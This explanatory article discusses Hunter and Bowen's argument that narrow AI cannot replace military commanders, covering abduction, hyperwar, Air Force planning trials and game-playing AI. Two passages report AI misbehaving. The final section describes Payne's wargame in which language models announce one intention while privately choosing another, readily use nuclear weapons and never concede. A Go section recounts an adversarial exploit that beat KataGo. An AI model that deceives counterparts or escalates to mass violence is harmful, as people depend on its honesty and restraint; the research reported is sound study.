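# Bleddyn Bowen and Cameron Hunter's critique of "kitsch" visions of AI-run warfare

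## The article, its authors and its argument in brief

Military command is the authority to order the use of armed force and the work of deciding how to use it. Since the mid-2010s, strategists, officials and companies have predicted that artificial intelligence (AI) will help commanders with those decisions or take some of them over. Hunter and Bowen (2023) reject this prediction in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*. They argue that the people who make it, whom they call "AI optimists", misunderstand both what current AI does and what war is. The phrase "kitsch visions of war" in the subtitle is their label for the picture of war they attribute to these optimists.

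Both authors worked at the University of Leicester's School of History, Politics and International Relations when the article came out. Cameron Hunter was a research associate in nuclear politics. Bleddyn Bowen, then an associate professor, studies strategic theory and space warfare and had published two books on war in space. By the time the podcast Angry Planet released its interview with them, *The Horror of AI Generals Making Command Decisions* (2025), Hunter had moved to the University of Copenhagen and Bowen was professor of astropolitics, the politics of outer space, at Durham.

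The *Journal of Strategic Studies* received the manuscript on 3 November 2022, accepted it on 24 July 2023 and published it online, free to read, on 7 August 2023. The print version followed in January 2024, in the first issue of volume 47. Hunter and Bowen submitted the article about four weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, which made large language models (programs trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next) widely known. They revised the article after that release.

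The title comes from Gilbert and Sullivan's comic opera *The Pirates of Penzance* (1879). In the song "I am the very model of a modern Major-General", Major-General Stanley boasts that he knows mathematics and history and can recognise a genuine Raphael, then admits that he knows next to nothing about tactics. The joke also fits a machine that has been trained on a vast amount of text but still cannot command. "Model" is also the usual word for a trained machine-learning system.

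### The argument as a chain of premises

Reconstructed from the abstract, the reasoning runs like this:

1. Decisions in war require abduction: inferring the explanation that would best account for an incomplete or surprising set of facts.
2. Machine learning works by induction: inferring a general pattern, or the next case, from past cases.
3. Neither form of inference can stand in for the other.
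4. So more data or more computing power will not produce a machine commander, whether for tactics or for strategy.

Hunter and Bowen also conclude that many defence and government leaders are acting on a false view of both AI and war.

In their third premise, Bowen and Hunter locate the obstacle in the kind of inference military AI systems make, and deny that a system's size has any bearing on it. This rules out an obvious reply, because if enough induction added up to abduction, an optimist could answer every failure by promising a larger system.

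How much Bowen and Hunter rule out is less clear than the "never" in their title suggests. Their abstract mentions AI's "limited utility in command", which leaves room for some use, and Angry Planet lists "the very real military uses of AI" among the interview's topics. But the forecasts they reject are about AI "assisting or making" command decisions, so their argument also covers software that only advises a commander.

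Hunter and Bowen are also firm that their argument covers tactics. Adam Aycock and William Glenney, two writers on naval strategy, wrote in 2021 that "AlphaGo ain't warfare, and it ain't strategy". AlphaGo is the Google DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Hunter and Bowen agree, but in an endnote they call that position "not pessimistic enough". To them, Aycock and Glenney seem to grant AI some tactical sense and do not examine the logic it uses to reach decisions.

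Hunter and Bowen raise a further obstacle, undecidability, in the endnotes but not in the abstract. They call it "the biggest hurdle we identify" and fault Kenneth Payne, the strategist who wrote *I, Warbot* (2021), for not engaging with it. A problem is undecidable when no algorithm can give the right answer to every instance of it. Their example is the card game Magic: The Gathering. Alex Churchill, Stella Biderman and Austin Herrick proved in 2019 that players can arrange its cards so that the game carries out any computation a computer could. Working out who will win is then at least as hard as working out whether an arbitrary program will ever stop running, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do that in general. In nearby notes, Hunter and Bowen cite work on checkers, which a computer has solved, and on Go. Their reasoning about war is presumably that if no algorithm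 can always work out who will win a card game with printed rules, a machine has even less to work with in a contest without agreed rules.

### Deduction, induction and abduction

Logicians usually distinguish three forms of inference. In a deduction, the conclusion must be true if the premises are. An induction moves from observed cases to a general pattern or to the next case, and its conclusion can be false even when every observation was accurate. David Hume's eighteenth-century problem of induction, one of the article's keywords, is that no number of past cases can prove that the next one will fit the pattern.

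Abduction also goes beyond its evidence, but it does so by inferring an explanation. Charles Sanders Peirce, the American philosopher who named it, said roughly that if someone observes a surprising fact, and the fact would be a matter of course if a certain hypothesis were true, there is reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true. Peirce was mostly interested in how people come up with hypotheses, but many philosophers now use the word for choosing the best of the explanations already proposed.

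Take an invented case. A commander is pursuing a beaten enemy towards a river and finds that the enemy has left the bridge standing.

Part of the commander's problem is deductive. The bridge can bear at most 40 tonnes and each tank weighs 60, so a tank would exceed the limit. Anyone who accepts the figures has to accept that conclusion, but it doesn't explain why the bridge is still there.

The staff can reason inductively from their records. Suppose the enemy has withdrawn across rivers 50 times in this war and blew up the bridge 46 times. Before the pursuit, the staff could sensibly have put the chance of finding this bridge destroyed at 92 per cent. Now that they have found it standing, they can look at the four earlier cases in which the bridge survived. If the charges failed to go off in three of those, the staff might put the chance that they failed here too at three in four. That estimate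 assumes that this withdrawal resembles the earlier ones. Four cases are very few, and the enemy knows its own habits as well as the staff do and could change them.

Abduction starts from a surprise, here that an army that nearly always destroys its bridges has left this one intact. The charges may have failed, or a rearguard may still be on the near bank and need a way home. The enemy may also plan to counter-attack over the bridge, or have trained its guns on the far exit to trap the pursuers. Any of these would explain the intact bridge, and each implies something else a patrol could look for, such as damaged detonator wires under the piers or shell craters where gunners have been finding the range. The commander settles on one explanation, often before the patrol is back, and advances or waits. Someone has to think of the explanations first, and the true one may have no precedent in the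 records.

On a coach journey late in life, the Duke of Wellington passed the time with the politician John Wilson Croker by predicting what country lay beyond each rise. When Croker was surprised at how often he was right, Wellington replied that the whole business of war was to find out what you don't know from what you do, which he called "guessing what was at the other side of the hill". Hunter and Bowen appear to use this remark, since a quotation from the *Croker Papers*, the published diaries and letters that record the story, directly follows their reference for abduction.

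### Command, tactics, strategy and friction

A command decision is a choice about how to use armed force, made by someone with the authority to order it. Angry Planet's list of topics includes the phrase "Targeting things is a command decision", by which the term would cover choosing a single target as well as planning a campaign.

Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general whose *On War* Hunter and Bowen cite in more than a dozen endnotes, distinguished tactics from strategy by purpose. Tactics is the use of armed forces in a fight, and strategy is the use of fights to achieve the object of the war. Modern staffs often put an operational level between the two. *Reinforcement Learning for decision support in defense and security*, a systematic review of one branch of machine learning, distinguishes the levels by scale and time: strategic decisions concern large, long-term goals, while operational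 and tactical ones have a smaller scope and a shorter time horizon. It also contrasts Clausewitz, for whom tactics was closer to an art, with the Swiss officer Antoine-Henri Jomini, whose more probabilistic approach was closer to a science. Hunter and Bowen's argument is firmly Clausewitzian.

Friction is Clausewitz's word for the accidents, errors and fatigue that make simple things hard in war. A messenger gets lost, rain turns a road to mud, or a tired battalion arrives three hours late. Each is trivial alone, but together they cause troops to depart from the plan and distort the reports a commander has to rely on.

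The other element is the opponent. Clausewitz compared war to a wrestling match in which each side tries to force the other to do its will. An essay on intelligent machines in chaotic warfare, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes his contrast between war and work on dead matter: "in war, the will is directed at an animate object that reacts". An enemy studies its opponent and has every reason to break a pattern once that opponent has begun to count on it.

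These two ideas give the first premise most of its plausibility. Because of friction, a commander's facts are incomplete and partly wrong, and because the enemy reacts, the past is a doubtful guide. The commander still has to work out what the fragments mean. Clausewitz called the ability to do this quickly *coup d'œil*, French for "glance". Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, define it as a cultivated capacity for "rapid holistic synthesis" and treat it as the essential intelligence of command.

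### Narrow AI and the debt to Erik Larson

The key technical term is narrow AI, which means AI built for a limited range of tasks. Hunter and Bowen use it as another name for machine learning. Engineers collect examples, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples. Nobody writes out the rule the program follows. Users then apply the trained program to new cases. Its success depends on those cases resembling the examples in the ways that matter, which is why Hunter and Bowen call the whole method inductive.

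General or "strong" AI, by contrast, could take on any intellectual task, as a person can. In an endnote, Hunter and Bowen write that it "only exists in science fiction" and that no known research programme could lead to it. They cite "a former insider", the computer scientist and entrepreneur Erik Larson.

Hunter and Bowen draw on Larson's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) for much more than that note. Larson argues that older, rule-based AI captured deduction and that machine learning captures induction, but that ordinary intelligence depends on abduction, which nobody knows how to program. Hunter and Bowen apply this argument to war, citing the book in nine of their 128 endnotes. In the acknowledgements, they thank Brian Weeden, a specialist in space security, for introducing them to it and "unwittingly providing the initial spark" for the article.

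Hunter and Bowen had mostly game-playing systems in mind. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It searched enormous numbers of positions and scored them largely by criteria that people had chosen, which is probably why Hunter and Bowen mark it as an exception in a note just before they turn to induction. IBM's Watson won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and they point out that its programmers had given it human-defined rules to guide its inductive inferences. AlphaGo followed in 2016. They also cite a February 2023 press report that a human had beaten a leading Go program. The winner, an amateur named Kellin Pelrine, used a weakness that another computer program had found.

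Two of their cases are closer to combat. In the AlphaDogfight trials of August 2020, a program beat a human F-16 pilot in simulated air combat. Hunter and Bowen endorse a doubt raised by the scholars Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay, who said that a simpler threat fooled the program once it had adapted to complex ones. Hunter and Bowen also cite a 2021 story in *The Times* that drones had used AI to hunt down fighters in Libya's civil war.

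Only two of the article's endnotes concern generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. One is for Palantir's AIP for Defense, which the company demonstrated in April 2023. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *War is messy. AI can't handle it* (2023), the system combined a chat interface built on a large language model with intelligence queries and a function that generated courses of action for commanders. The other is for a July 2023 paper by Sina Alemohammad and colleagues, who found that image generators trained repeatedly on their own output lose quality or variety unless each round includes enough fresh real data.

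## The claims about AI and fast war that the authors dispute

Hunter and Bowen dispute three beliefs: that the side that decides faster wins, that programs that win games have some of a commander's skill, and that simulated battles can make up for a shortage of real ones. Few of the writers they cite hold all three without reservation. The clearest optimists are John Allen, a retired US Marine Corps general, and Amir Husain, founder of the AI company SparkCognition, who together gave the word "hyperwar" its current meaning. Kenneth Payne, whose work appears in 16 of the 128 endnotes of *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, gets much more attention but is harder to place. Hunter and Bowen complain that he calls some aspects of war "less bounded" and later calls war unbounded, but a thorough optimist would be unlikely to say either.

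Hunter and Bowen also cite several writers whose views are closer to their own. Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay argued in 2022 that AI makes people more important in war. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), Lindsay doubts that war offers the institutional conditions that make commercial AI work. Frank Hoffman, an American defence analyst, concluded in 2017 that war would remain politically directed violence full of friction, even with intelligent machines at every level. In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022), Johnson denies that AI can reliably complement people in judging a strategic situation, "let alone replace" them. Hunter and Bowen mostly cite these four for particular remarks about speed, friction or games.

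### Speed

The OODA loop comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot turned theorist. A pilot observes, orients, decides and acts, then observes the result and repeats the cycle. In the popular version, the pilot with the quicker loop acts while the opponent is still responding to a situation that has already changed. After a few cycles, the slower pilot's decisions no longer fit the fight very well.

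Allen and Husain took this idea to its limit. American Security Project's *Hyperwar* quotes their 2017 definition of hyperwar as a conflict in which human decision-making is "almost entirely absent" from the loop, so that each cycle takes almost no time. In an interview in C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017), Husain said commanders would still supply the intent while machines did much of the fighting. Husain and Allen's second mark of hyperwar is concurrency, meaning that machines could make thousands of separate decisions at once without further human input. According to the summary of a talk by Allen and Husain (2021), in *AI Will Change War*, Allen also said that rapid American movement through the loop would force opponents to try to cut their own loop times to zero, and that moral collapse would follow, breaking their will.

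Husain's own forecast was more qualified than the word "hyperwar" suggests. He told C4ISRNET that people would still decide whether to start a war, and that pulling the trigger might need a human "for the foreseeable future", particularly in low-intensity conflict. Asked whether hyperwar would make Clausewitz's account of chance obsolete, he said no. His evidence was thin, though. He offered thought experiments, such as an old fighter that beats a newer one because it no longer has a pilot's body to protect, and the original essay made its case through fictional vignettes. Hunter and Bowen cite a later Husain essay that also uses the word, but in a note about a simulated dogfight.

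Governments made promises that fell well short of hyperwar. In the public summary of its 2018 AI strategy, the US Department of Defense said that AI could generate options and help commanders choose among them. In 2022 it set out Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a plan to link the sensors and weapons of all the US armed services. As Johnson describes it, AI would help gather and make sense of information so that the decision cycle ran faster than an adversary's. Britain's Ministry of Defence promised the same year to adopt AI "at pace and scale". Hunter and Bowen object to these promises as well as to hyperwar, because they think narrow AI cannot make sense of a situation.

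They also draw on Keith Dear, a Royal Air Force officer who wrote about AI and decision-making in 2019, and on John Arquilla's book *Bitskrieg* (2021). Arquilla is now hard to class as an optimist, if he ever was one, because he argues in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (2026) that AI-aided air power failed in the war on Iran.

Bowen and Hunter dispute the value of speed because they think a machine cannot work out what a puzzling set of facts means. Without that understanding, deciding faster only means acting on the wrong interpretation sooner. If an enemy has left a bridge intact as a trap, a commander who misjudges it in eight seconds reaches the trap earlier than one who takes an hour to make the same mistake.

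Boyd's ideas support Hunter and Bowen's case more than they seem to expect. In one endnote they list "direct favourable references" in books by Payne and Johnson, apparently references to Boyd, as if these marked a writer as an optimist. Yet Johnson uses Boyd to argue against the cult of speed. He separates the "simple" loop of the popular diagrams from the "real" loop that Boyd presented in 1995. In the real loop, orientation matters most. It consists of a person's culture and experience, new information, and the effort of fitting these together, and it shapes what that person notices. Johnson also quotes Boyd's point that the fast rhythm of the lower levels has to fit within the slower rhythm of the higher ones, so a machine that speeds up an artillery battery does not by itself speed up a campaign. A year before Hunter and Bowen published, Johnson even drew the contrast that people use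 abductive reasoning and machines do not.

The best reply is that in some fights a slow answer is as bad as a wrong one. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told 80,000 Hours that armed forces have had air and missile defences with an automated mode since at least the 1980s, because crews may not have time to respond to incoming missiles. Speed can also matter across a whole campaign. In *Interview with a drone expert on the future of AI warfare*, Scharre says a faster force can leave its enemy "constantly trying to respond to what happened six hours ago", and gives the 2003 advance on Baghdad as his example. Human staffs ran that advance, so it is evidence that speed helps, but not that machines should command.

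Scharre also recalls a question from Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense: what should the United States do if a competitor's machines make worse decisions, but make them faster? The answer depends on how soon a mistake has consequences. A ship's crew that deliberates over an incoming missile loses the ship, but a government that misreads its enemy may have months to discover the error, and gains nothing from having made it quickly. Hunter and Bowen's argument is therefore weaker for tactics than for strategy, though they concede nothing on tactics.

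The idea of hyperwar has resurfaced since Hunter and Bowen's article. Scharre describes a "battlefield singularity", a term he takes from Chinese scholars, in which combat becomes too fast for humans to control. He thinks this might take several decades, and compares the people involved to a coach on the sidelines who can change the general guidance but not the play. He regards human control as essential, and uses the case of Stanislav Petrov to explain why. In September 1983 Petrov was on duty in a Soviet bunker when a warning system reported five incoming American missiles. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five. He also knew that the satellite system was new and that ground radars had detected nothing, so he correctly reported a malfunction. This was abduction under extreme time pressure, and it fits Hunter and Bowen's case well. But the interviewer, Luisa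 Rodriguez, fairly objected that language models now have much of the same background knowledge, and might also flag five missiles as too few for a first strike.

The boldest recent claim comes from the military historian Lacey (2026), in *Humanity's Last Order*. He predicts that AI will entirely control at least the decisive early engagements of wars after 2030, and that any force that keeps people in the loop, or even supervising it, "will lose". His forecast depends on AI first advancing from narrow AI, as he classes today's systems, to general AI. His view of narrow AI is therefore fairly close to Hunter and Bowen's. Hunter and Bowen call general AI science fiction, whereas Lacey still arrives at 2035 after doubling the most pessimistic forecast he considers. An argument about the limits of induction cannot settle that disagreement unless it also shows that future systems will be inductive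 in the same way as today's.

#### The Air Force trials

The best evidence from working software comes from a series of US Air Force trials in 2025 called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In the second trial, seven teams had two weeks to build software that chose the best available weapon for a target someone had already identified. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software answered in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as people working without it, with comparable accuracy. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three (Breaking Defense, 2025). That is roughly 400 times faster per plan, though not all of the software's plans would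 have worked.

In the third trial, in September 2025, the software had the harder task of building whole courses of action that allowed for fuel, timing, risk and routes. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that it did so in under a minute, while people typically took around 19 minutes. The best system's plans were viable and tactically valid 97 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for people's plans.

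Those numbers compare the best machine with typical human performance, which favors the machine. Ashley Nguyen, an Air Force lieutenant who took part, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave people a starting point. Still, the result counts against Hunter and Bowen's view that AI won't be much use even in assisting command, because here it assisted with tactical planning and beat unaided people on both quality and speed.

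Hunter and Bowen can answer that the organisers had supplied the situation, and the software had to search within it for workable combinations of aircraft, weapons and routes, which needs little abduction. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the problems in the third trial included an anomalous electromagnetic signal and a disabled Navy vessel adrift. Planning a response to a strange signal is a different task from working out its cause. A trial that tested Hunter and Bowen's thesis would require the software to identify a cause it had not met before, and would let an opponent try to mislead it.

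Military Strategy Magazine reports that language models did worse in other experiments, at the US Army War College. They could not calculate reliably, and they lacked real geospatial reasoning and dependable long-term memory. This is a weaker objection than Hunter and Bowen's, because engineers can connect a language model to a calculator, a map and a database. If Hunter and Bowen are right, such tools would not solve the problem they describe.

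### Games

Computers have an impressive record in games. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3½ points to 2½, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol by four games to one. The AlphaDogfight winner, a program by the small company Heron Systems, won all five of its fights against the F-16 pilot. Hunter and Bowen cite an article by two American officers, Jazmin Furtado and Chris Dylewski, who argue in its title that the result "should scare the Air Force straight … into scaling AI efforts".

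A dogfight looks more like war than Go does, but the program was given its opponent's exact position, fought with guns alone, and had no mission beyond the duel. Three years later, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the Air Force flew an AI-controlled F-16 against a piloted one. That test answers the complaint that such programs work only in simulators, but flying an aircraft is a different task from commanding forces. The endnote that lists Furtado and Dylewski also cites a page of Johnson's article where he argues against the optimists' inference. He puts AlphaDogfight among the narrow tasks at which AI excels, then says that such systems are "found wanting" on political and moral questions, such as when a state should sue for peace. He adds that an adversary rarely plays by the same rules and will often try to change them.

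Hunter and Bowen also accuse the optimists of choosing their games selectively, preferring to talk about those in which players can always see the whole board. They note that many manual wargames avoid centring everything on battle and take care to simulate friction.

Even there, machines can fail in strange ways. In 2023 the amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a program stronger than any human professional. He slowly surrounded one of its groups of stones while playing distracting moves elsewhere, and the program did not respond until it was too late. A decent club player would have seen the danger. Researchers later trained KataGo to resist this trick, but new attacks still beat it. Such weaknesses matter more to a commander than the average score, since an enemy will look for the one trick that works and repeat it. But the attackers needed a great many practice games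 against the program to find its weakness, and an enemy in war may not get that practice.

#### Undecidability

Hunter and Bowen's most ambitious argument about games draws on Magic: The Gathering. In the proof by Churchill and his colleagues, creatures on the table serve as the cells of a computer's memory, and a creature's type stands for the symbol in its cell. When a creature dies, other cards automatically replace it with one of a specified type, which rewrites the cell. By this stage neither player has a real choice left, and the first player wins if and only if the simulated program eventually stops.

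No algorithm can always predict whether a program will stop. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on itself, then runs forever if the checker predicts it will stop and stops if the checker predicts it will run forever. The checker would be wrong either way, so it cannot exist, and neither can a machine that always predicts the winner of a game of Magic.

The proof is sound, but it supports Hunter and Bowen's argument about war less than they suggest. Even when a problem is undecidable, an algorithm can do well in most of the cases that come up. Nobody has solved chess, but programs have been beating champions at it since 1997. A Magic program could likewise play strongly without ever meeting the bizarre position that Churchill and his colleagues built.

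Humans cannot name the winner of every such Magic position either, and generals do not win by calculating the outcome of a war from its opening moves. Hunter and Bowen would need to show that the human mind can do something no algorithm can. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued this from Gödel's incompleteness theorems, but most logicians have rejected his argument.

It is also unclear whether the theorem applies to war at all. The construction relies on exact rules and an endless supply of creatures, whereas war has no rulebook and a finite supply of everything. Hunter and Bowen could answer that the lack of a rulebook makes the machine's position worse, and they may well be right. In that case the trouble comes from the open-endedness of war, and Clausewitz's account of that does not depend on Turing's work.

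Shortly after the Magic argument, Hunter and Bowen cite a newspaper story about Paul the octopus, who picked the winners of eight football matches in a row around the 2010 World Cup. Presumably the joke is that a run of correct predictions does not prove understanding. This is a good warning about forecasting tools with short records, but it doesn't apply to AlphaGo, because a coin would get eight calls right about once in 256 tries, while luck cannot explain beating Lee Sedol at Go.

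### Simulation

Machine learning needs many examples, and wars are too rare and too different from one another to supply them. Optimists hope to generate more through simulation. Husain predicted in 2017 that combat algorithms would evolve in "synthetic, simulated environments" before anyone deployed them. RealClearWire's *The Machines Are Here* (2025) offers a more recent version, in which a Norwegian commander in Tromsø runs thousands of Arctic scenarios overnight and wakes to a library of strategies, each with its reasoning attached.

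Hunter and Bowen discuss an earlier attempt to simulate a battle on computers. On 26 February 1991, US armoured cavalry met Iraq's Republican Guard in a sandstorm near a map line called 73 Easting. The Americans destroyed dozens of armoured vehicles, most of them within about an hour, and lost very few of their own. DARPA then had researchers reconstruct the battle by interviewing the soldiers, surveying the ground and tracing individual vehicles minute by minute. Users could watch the fight from any vehicle, or change something and rerun it.

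The authors' objection to this has to be inferred from their sources. Soon after discussing 73 Easting, they cite a paper by Alemohammad and colleagues on image generators that get worse when trained on their own output. Their point seems to be that a simulation can only return what its makers put into it. The reconstruction held one battle in great detail, but every altered version of that battle depended on someone's assumptions about how Iraqis and Americans would have behaved. Johnson sees the same problem in its purest form in nuclear war, where the lack of data would force an AI to learn from synthetic crises.

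Synthetic experience can train an AI very well. In 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games, and became stronger than AlphaGo. This worked because the rules of Go simulate the game perfectly, so a position that wins in training also wins in a real match. Some parts of war can be simulated almost as well. Engineers know how far a tank can drive on a full load of fuel and what a shell does to its armour, but they cannot predict with nearly the same confidence when a frightened battalion will run.

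Simulations have gaps even on the physical side. Henley reports that the Air Force could not fully build weather into its DASH simulations, so staff added airfield closures and delays by hand. Weather was a major factor at 73 Easting, because American gunners had thermal sights that could pick out targets through the blowing sand.

A simulation can still be useful without being a faithful copy. In the 1990s the analyst Stephen Biddle used the 73 Easting data to ask why the Americans had won with so few losses. He reran the battle in simulation without the Americans' thermal sights, and again without some of the Iraqis' mistakes, such as poorly prepared positions and a failure to post proper lookouts. American losses rose sharply in both cases, and he concluded that advanced technology had been so deadly because the enemy was unskilled. Biddle had to think of this explanation himself before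 he could use the computer to test it.

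## What "kitsch" means here and whether the charge is fair

Art dealers in Munich began using the word "kitsch" in the 1860s and 1870s for cheap, sentimental pictures that sold well. The word still implies more than poor quality. A kitsch painting of an Alpine sunset gives viewers an easy, pleasant feeling, and the painter leaves out anything that might spoil it.

Hunter and Bowen use "kitsch" in the subtitle of *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, but not in its abstract, keywords or endnotes, and the endnotes cite no theorist of kitsch. Readers can infer what the charge means from the beliefs they attack. The most natural reading is that a vision of war is kitsch if it leaves out whatever makes command hard and appeals to people partly for that reason.

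Milan Kundera's account of kitsch is a useful comparison, though nothing in Hunter and Bowen's notes suggests they drew on it. In *The Unbearable Lightness of Being* (1984), he describes kitsch as an ideal that shuts out whatever people find unacceptable in human existence, starting with excrement. He illustrates its characteristic emotion with someone who sheds one tear at how lovely it is to see children running on the grass, and a second at how lovely it is to be moved, along with all mankind, by such a sight. For Kundera, the second tear makes the feeling kitsch. A military equivalent would leave out the corpses, confusion and political quarrels, and let officers enjoy seeing themselves as modern commanders who have risen above them.

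### Simplification, sentiment and determinism

The best-supported part of the charge is that optimists reduce war to battle. Hunter and Bowen call this "battle-centrism" in their endnote on wargames. The topics Angry Planet lists for its interview with them include "Killing more doesn't mean winning more" and "The enemy gets a vote". They reject the idea that a side can win by finding and destroying targets faster than its opponent, without having to work out why the opponent is fighting or what would make it stop. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde (2025), in *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War*, see something similar in how armed forces already fight, which they describe as increasingly a contest with "a one-dimensional, digital representation of the enemy".

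But every map simplifies, and so did Clausewitz when he compared war to a wrestling match. Simplifying is a fault only when it leaves out something that would change the decision. For a planner, that includes the enemy's reasons for fighting but not the colour of its trucks.

The evidence for sentiment is weaker. Hunter and Bowen's title mocks a vain general, and Americans are flattered by the promise that their machines will decide so quickly that the enemy's will collapses. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025), an article on unmanned war, identifies the likely emotion, arguing that new military capabilities have always "conjured illusions of control over war's violent nature". The simulation of 73 Easting would fit Kundera's account of kitsch well, since it let an army replay one of its most lopsided victories from any vehicle. But plenty of forecasts of machine-run war are grim, including the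 prediction that machines will push American officers out of the decisive fight.

One of the article's keywords is technological determinism, the belief that technology by itself settles how war and society develop. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman (2022) gives a clear example in *Imaginaries of omniscience*. In February 2021, a US commission on AI and national security previewed its final report with a slide that read "AI will transform all aspects of military affairs". Suchman calls such statements "more faith-based than demonstrable" and notes that the commission treated any known weakness in the technology as a reason to invest more. By that reasoning, no failure can count against the forecast. Hunter and Bowen challenge this reasoning when they claim that more data and computing power will not solve the problem.

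Determinism and kitsch can still come apart. Someone can believe that machine command is inevitable and dread it.

### How the charge differs from error, hype and Suchman's critique

A person who is wrong about what a program can do should change their mind when it fails a test. The charge of kitsch suggests that some people don't because they like the vision of AI-run warfare. Hype is exaggeration for effect, usually by someone with something to sell, who may not believe it. When a company demonstrates an AI planning tool to a general, the demonstration may be hype, but any kitsch would be in what the general wants to believe about war.

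Suchman criticises the "imaginary" of complete, real-time awareness of everything that matters across a theatre of war. An imaginary here is a shared picture of a desirable future that guides what institutions fund and build. Suchman argues that this one depends on treating the ambiguities of life on the ground as noise, from which a good enough system could extract a clear signal, and that pursuing this clarity helps to produce new enemies. Hunter and Bowen cite Suchman's article twice and call it a "comprehensive analysis" of favourable references to Boyd. But their own objection would still apply if the sensors worked perfectly, because in their view a machine that had every fact would still be unable to work out what the facts meant.

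### A sober forecast

The charge is easy to make against hyperwar, but harder to make against the Alan Turing Institute's *AI Won't Replace the General* (2025). This study of AI in British battlefield command draws on existing research and on interviews with defence practitioners, lawyers and people responsible for adopting AI. It concludes that AI promises greater agility and visibility, but it also discusses technical limits, legal accountability and the role of private companies, and predicts that integration "will not follow a linear path". It makes the large claim that AI will change how command posts work and how soldiers see themselves, but it doesn't reduce war to battle or present the outcome as automatic.

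It would also be unfair to call Gallitelli's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (2025) kitsch. Gallitelli, an Italian army major, examines COA-GPT, an experimental program that drafts courses of action. He credits AI with speeding up operations, producing more options and easing the mental load on commanders and staff, yet his subtitle is "The Forgotten Lessons on the Nature of War".

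Hunter and Bowen also object to such advisory software, but the word "kitsch" adds nothing to that objection, which depends entirely on the argument about induction and abduction.

That argument has some force even when an AI only gives advice, as a fictional scene in Military Strategy Magazine shows. An AI system reports a swarm of drones over the Baltics with 98.7 per cent confidence and recommends lethal fire. The officer on duty, Rostova, fears starting a wider war and asks a unit on the ground to look first. The prose is lurid, with a "blood-red glow" on her exhausted face, but the scene includes the doubt and political danger that a kitsch picture would leave out. Rostova makes the final decision, but the system has already made an important one by selecting a single explanation for what the sensors detected. If it had reported unidentified objects and offered three possible explanations,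 she would have had a different decision to make.

### Can machines make the inference?

The charge of kitsch depends on the premise that machines cannot cope with deception, surprise or other people's intentions. If they could, the optimists might be naive about war and still be right that machines could command in it.

Some narrow systems fail just as Hunter and Bowen would expect. Another essay in Military Strategy Magazine describes a DARPA program for detecting human movement that missed marines who approached by somersaulting or hiding under cardboard boxes. The program had learned what people look like when they walk, so it didn't recognize the marines, whereas a sentry who saw a box crossing a field would wonder what was moving it.

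But AI researchers increasingly treat abduction as something to test for. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) lists it among cognitive abilities and describes "the generation of new explanatory hypotheses" as a key feature. It cites a 2020 paper by Chandra Bhagavatula and colleagues, who gave programs the beginning and end of a short story and asked which of two explanations better connected them. The best program chose correctly about 69 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent for people. By 2021 a program called UNICORN had reached 87 per cent. These programs had learned from examples, so induction in training had made them fairly good at choosing explanations. The test didn't require them to come up with explanations, the part of abduction that interested Peirce most.

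#### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne, the strategist Hunter and Bowen argue with most, has since run an experiment much closer to their subject. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne had three language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning during these games.

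On every turn, each model assessed the situation and its opponent, then forecast the opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw them described in words, without numbers. Occasionally the program replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to imitate an accident, and told only the side whose action it had changed.

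The models readily used nuclear weapons. Claude used at least tactical ones in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because an accident had worsened a choice that was already extreme. No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when losing.

The written reasoning bears more directly on abduction. One model wrote that the repeated mismatch between its rival's announcements and actions meant "either deliberate deception or poor impulse control", and chose to assume deception. This has the form of an abduction, because the model started with a puzzling fact and chose between two possible explanations. In a similar case, Claude kept exceeding its stated intentions, and GPT-5.2 attributed this to "poor self-calibration". Payne thinks this was a misreading, because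 Claude was doing it on purpose.

The forecasts were often good. On Payne's scale of actions, where all-out nuclear war scored 1,000, Claude's predictions missed by an average of 85 points in games without a deadline, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. Deadlines exposed a weakness in the forecasts. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, usually after showing restraint, but won six of eight with a time limit. In one timed game, it held back for 18 turns. Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of saying one thing and doing another and predicted an all-out conventional effort, but GPT-5.2 chose a broad nuclear campaign, which an accident turned into all-out nuclear war.

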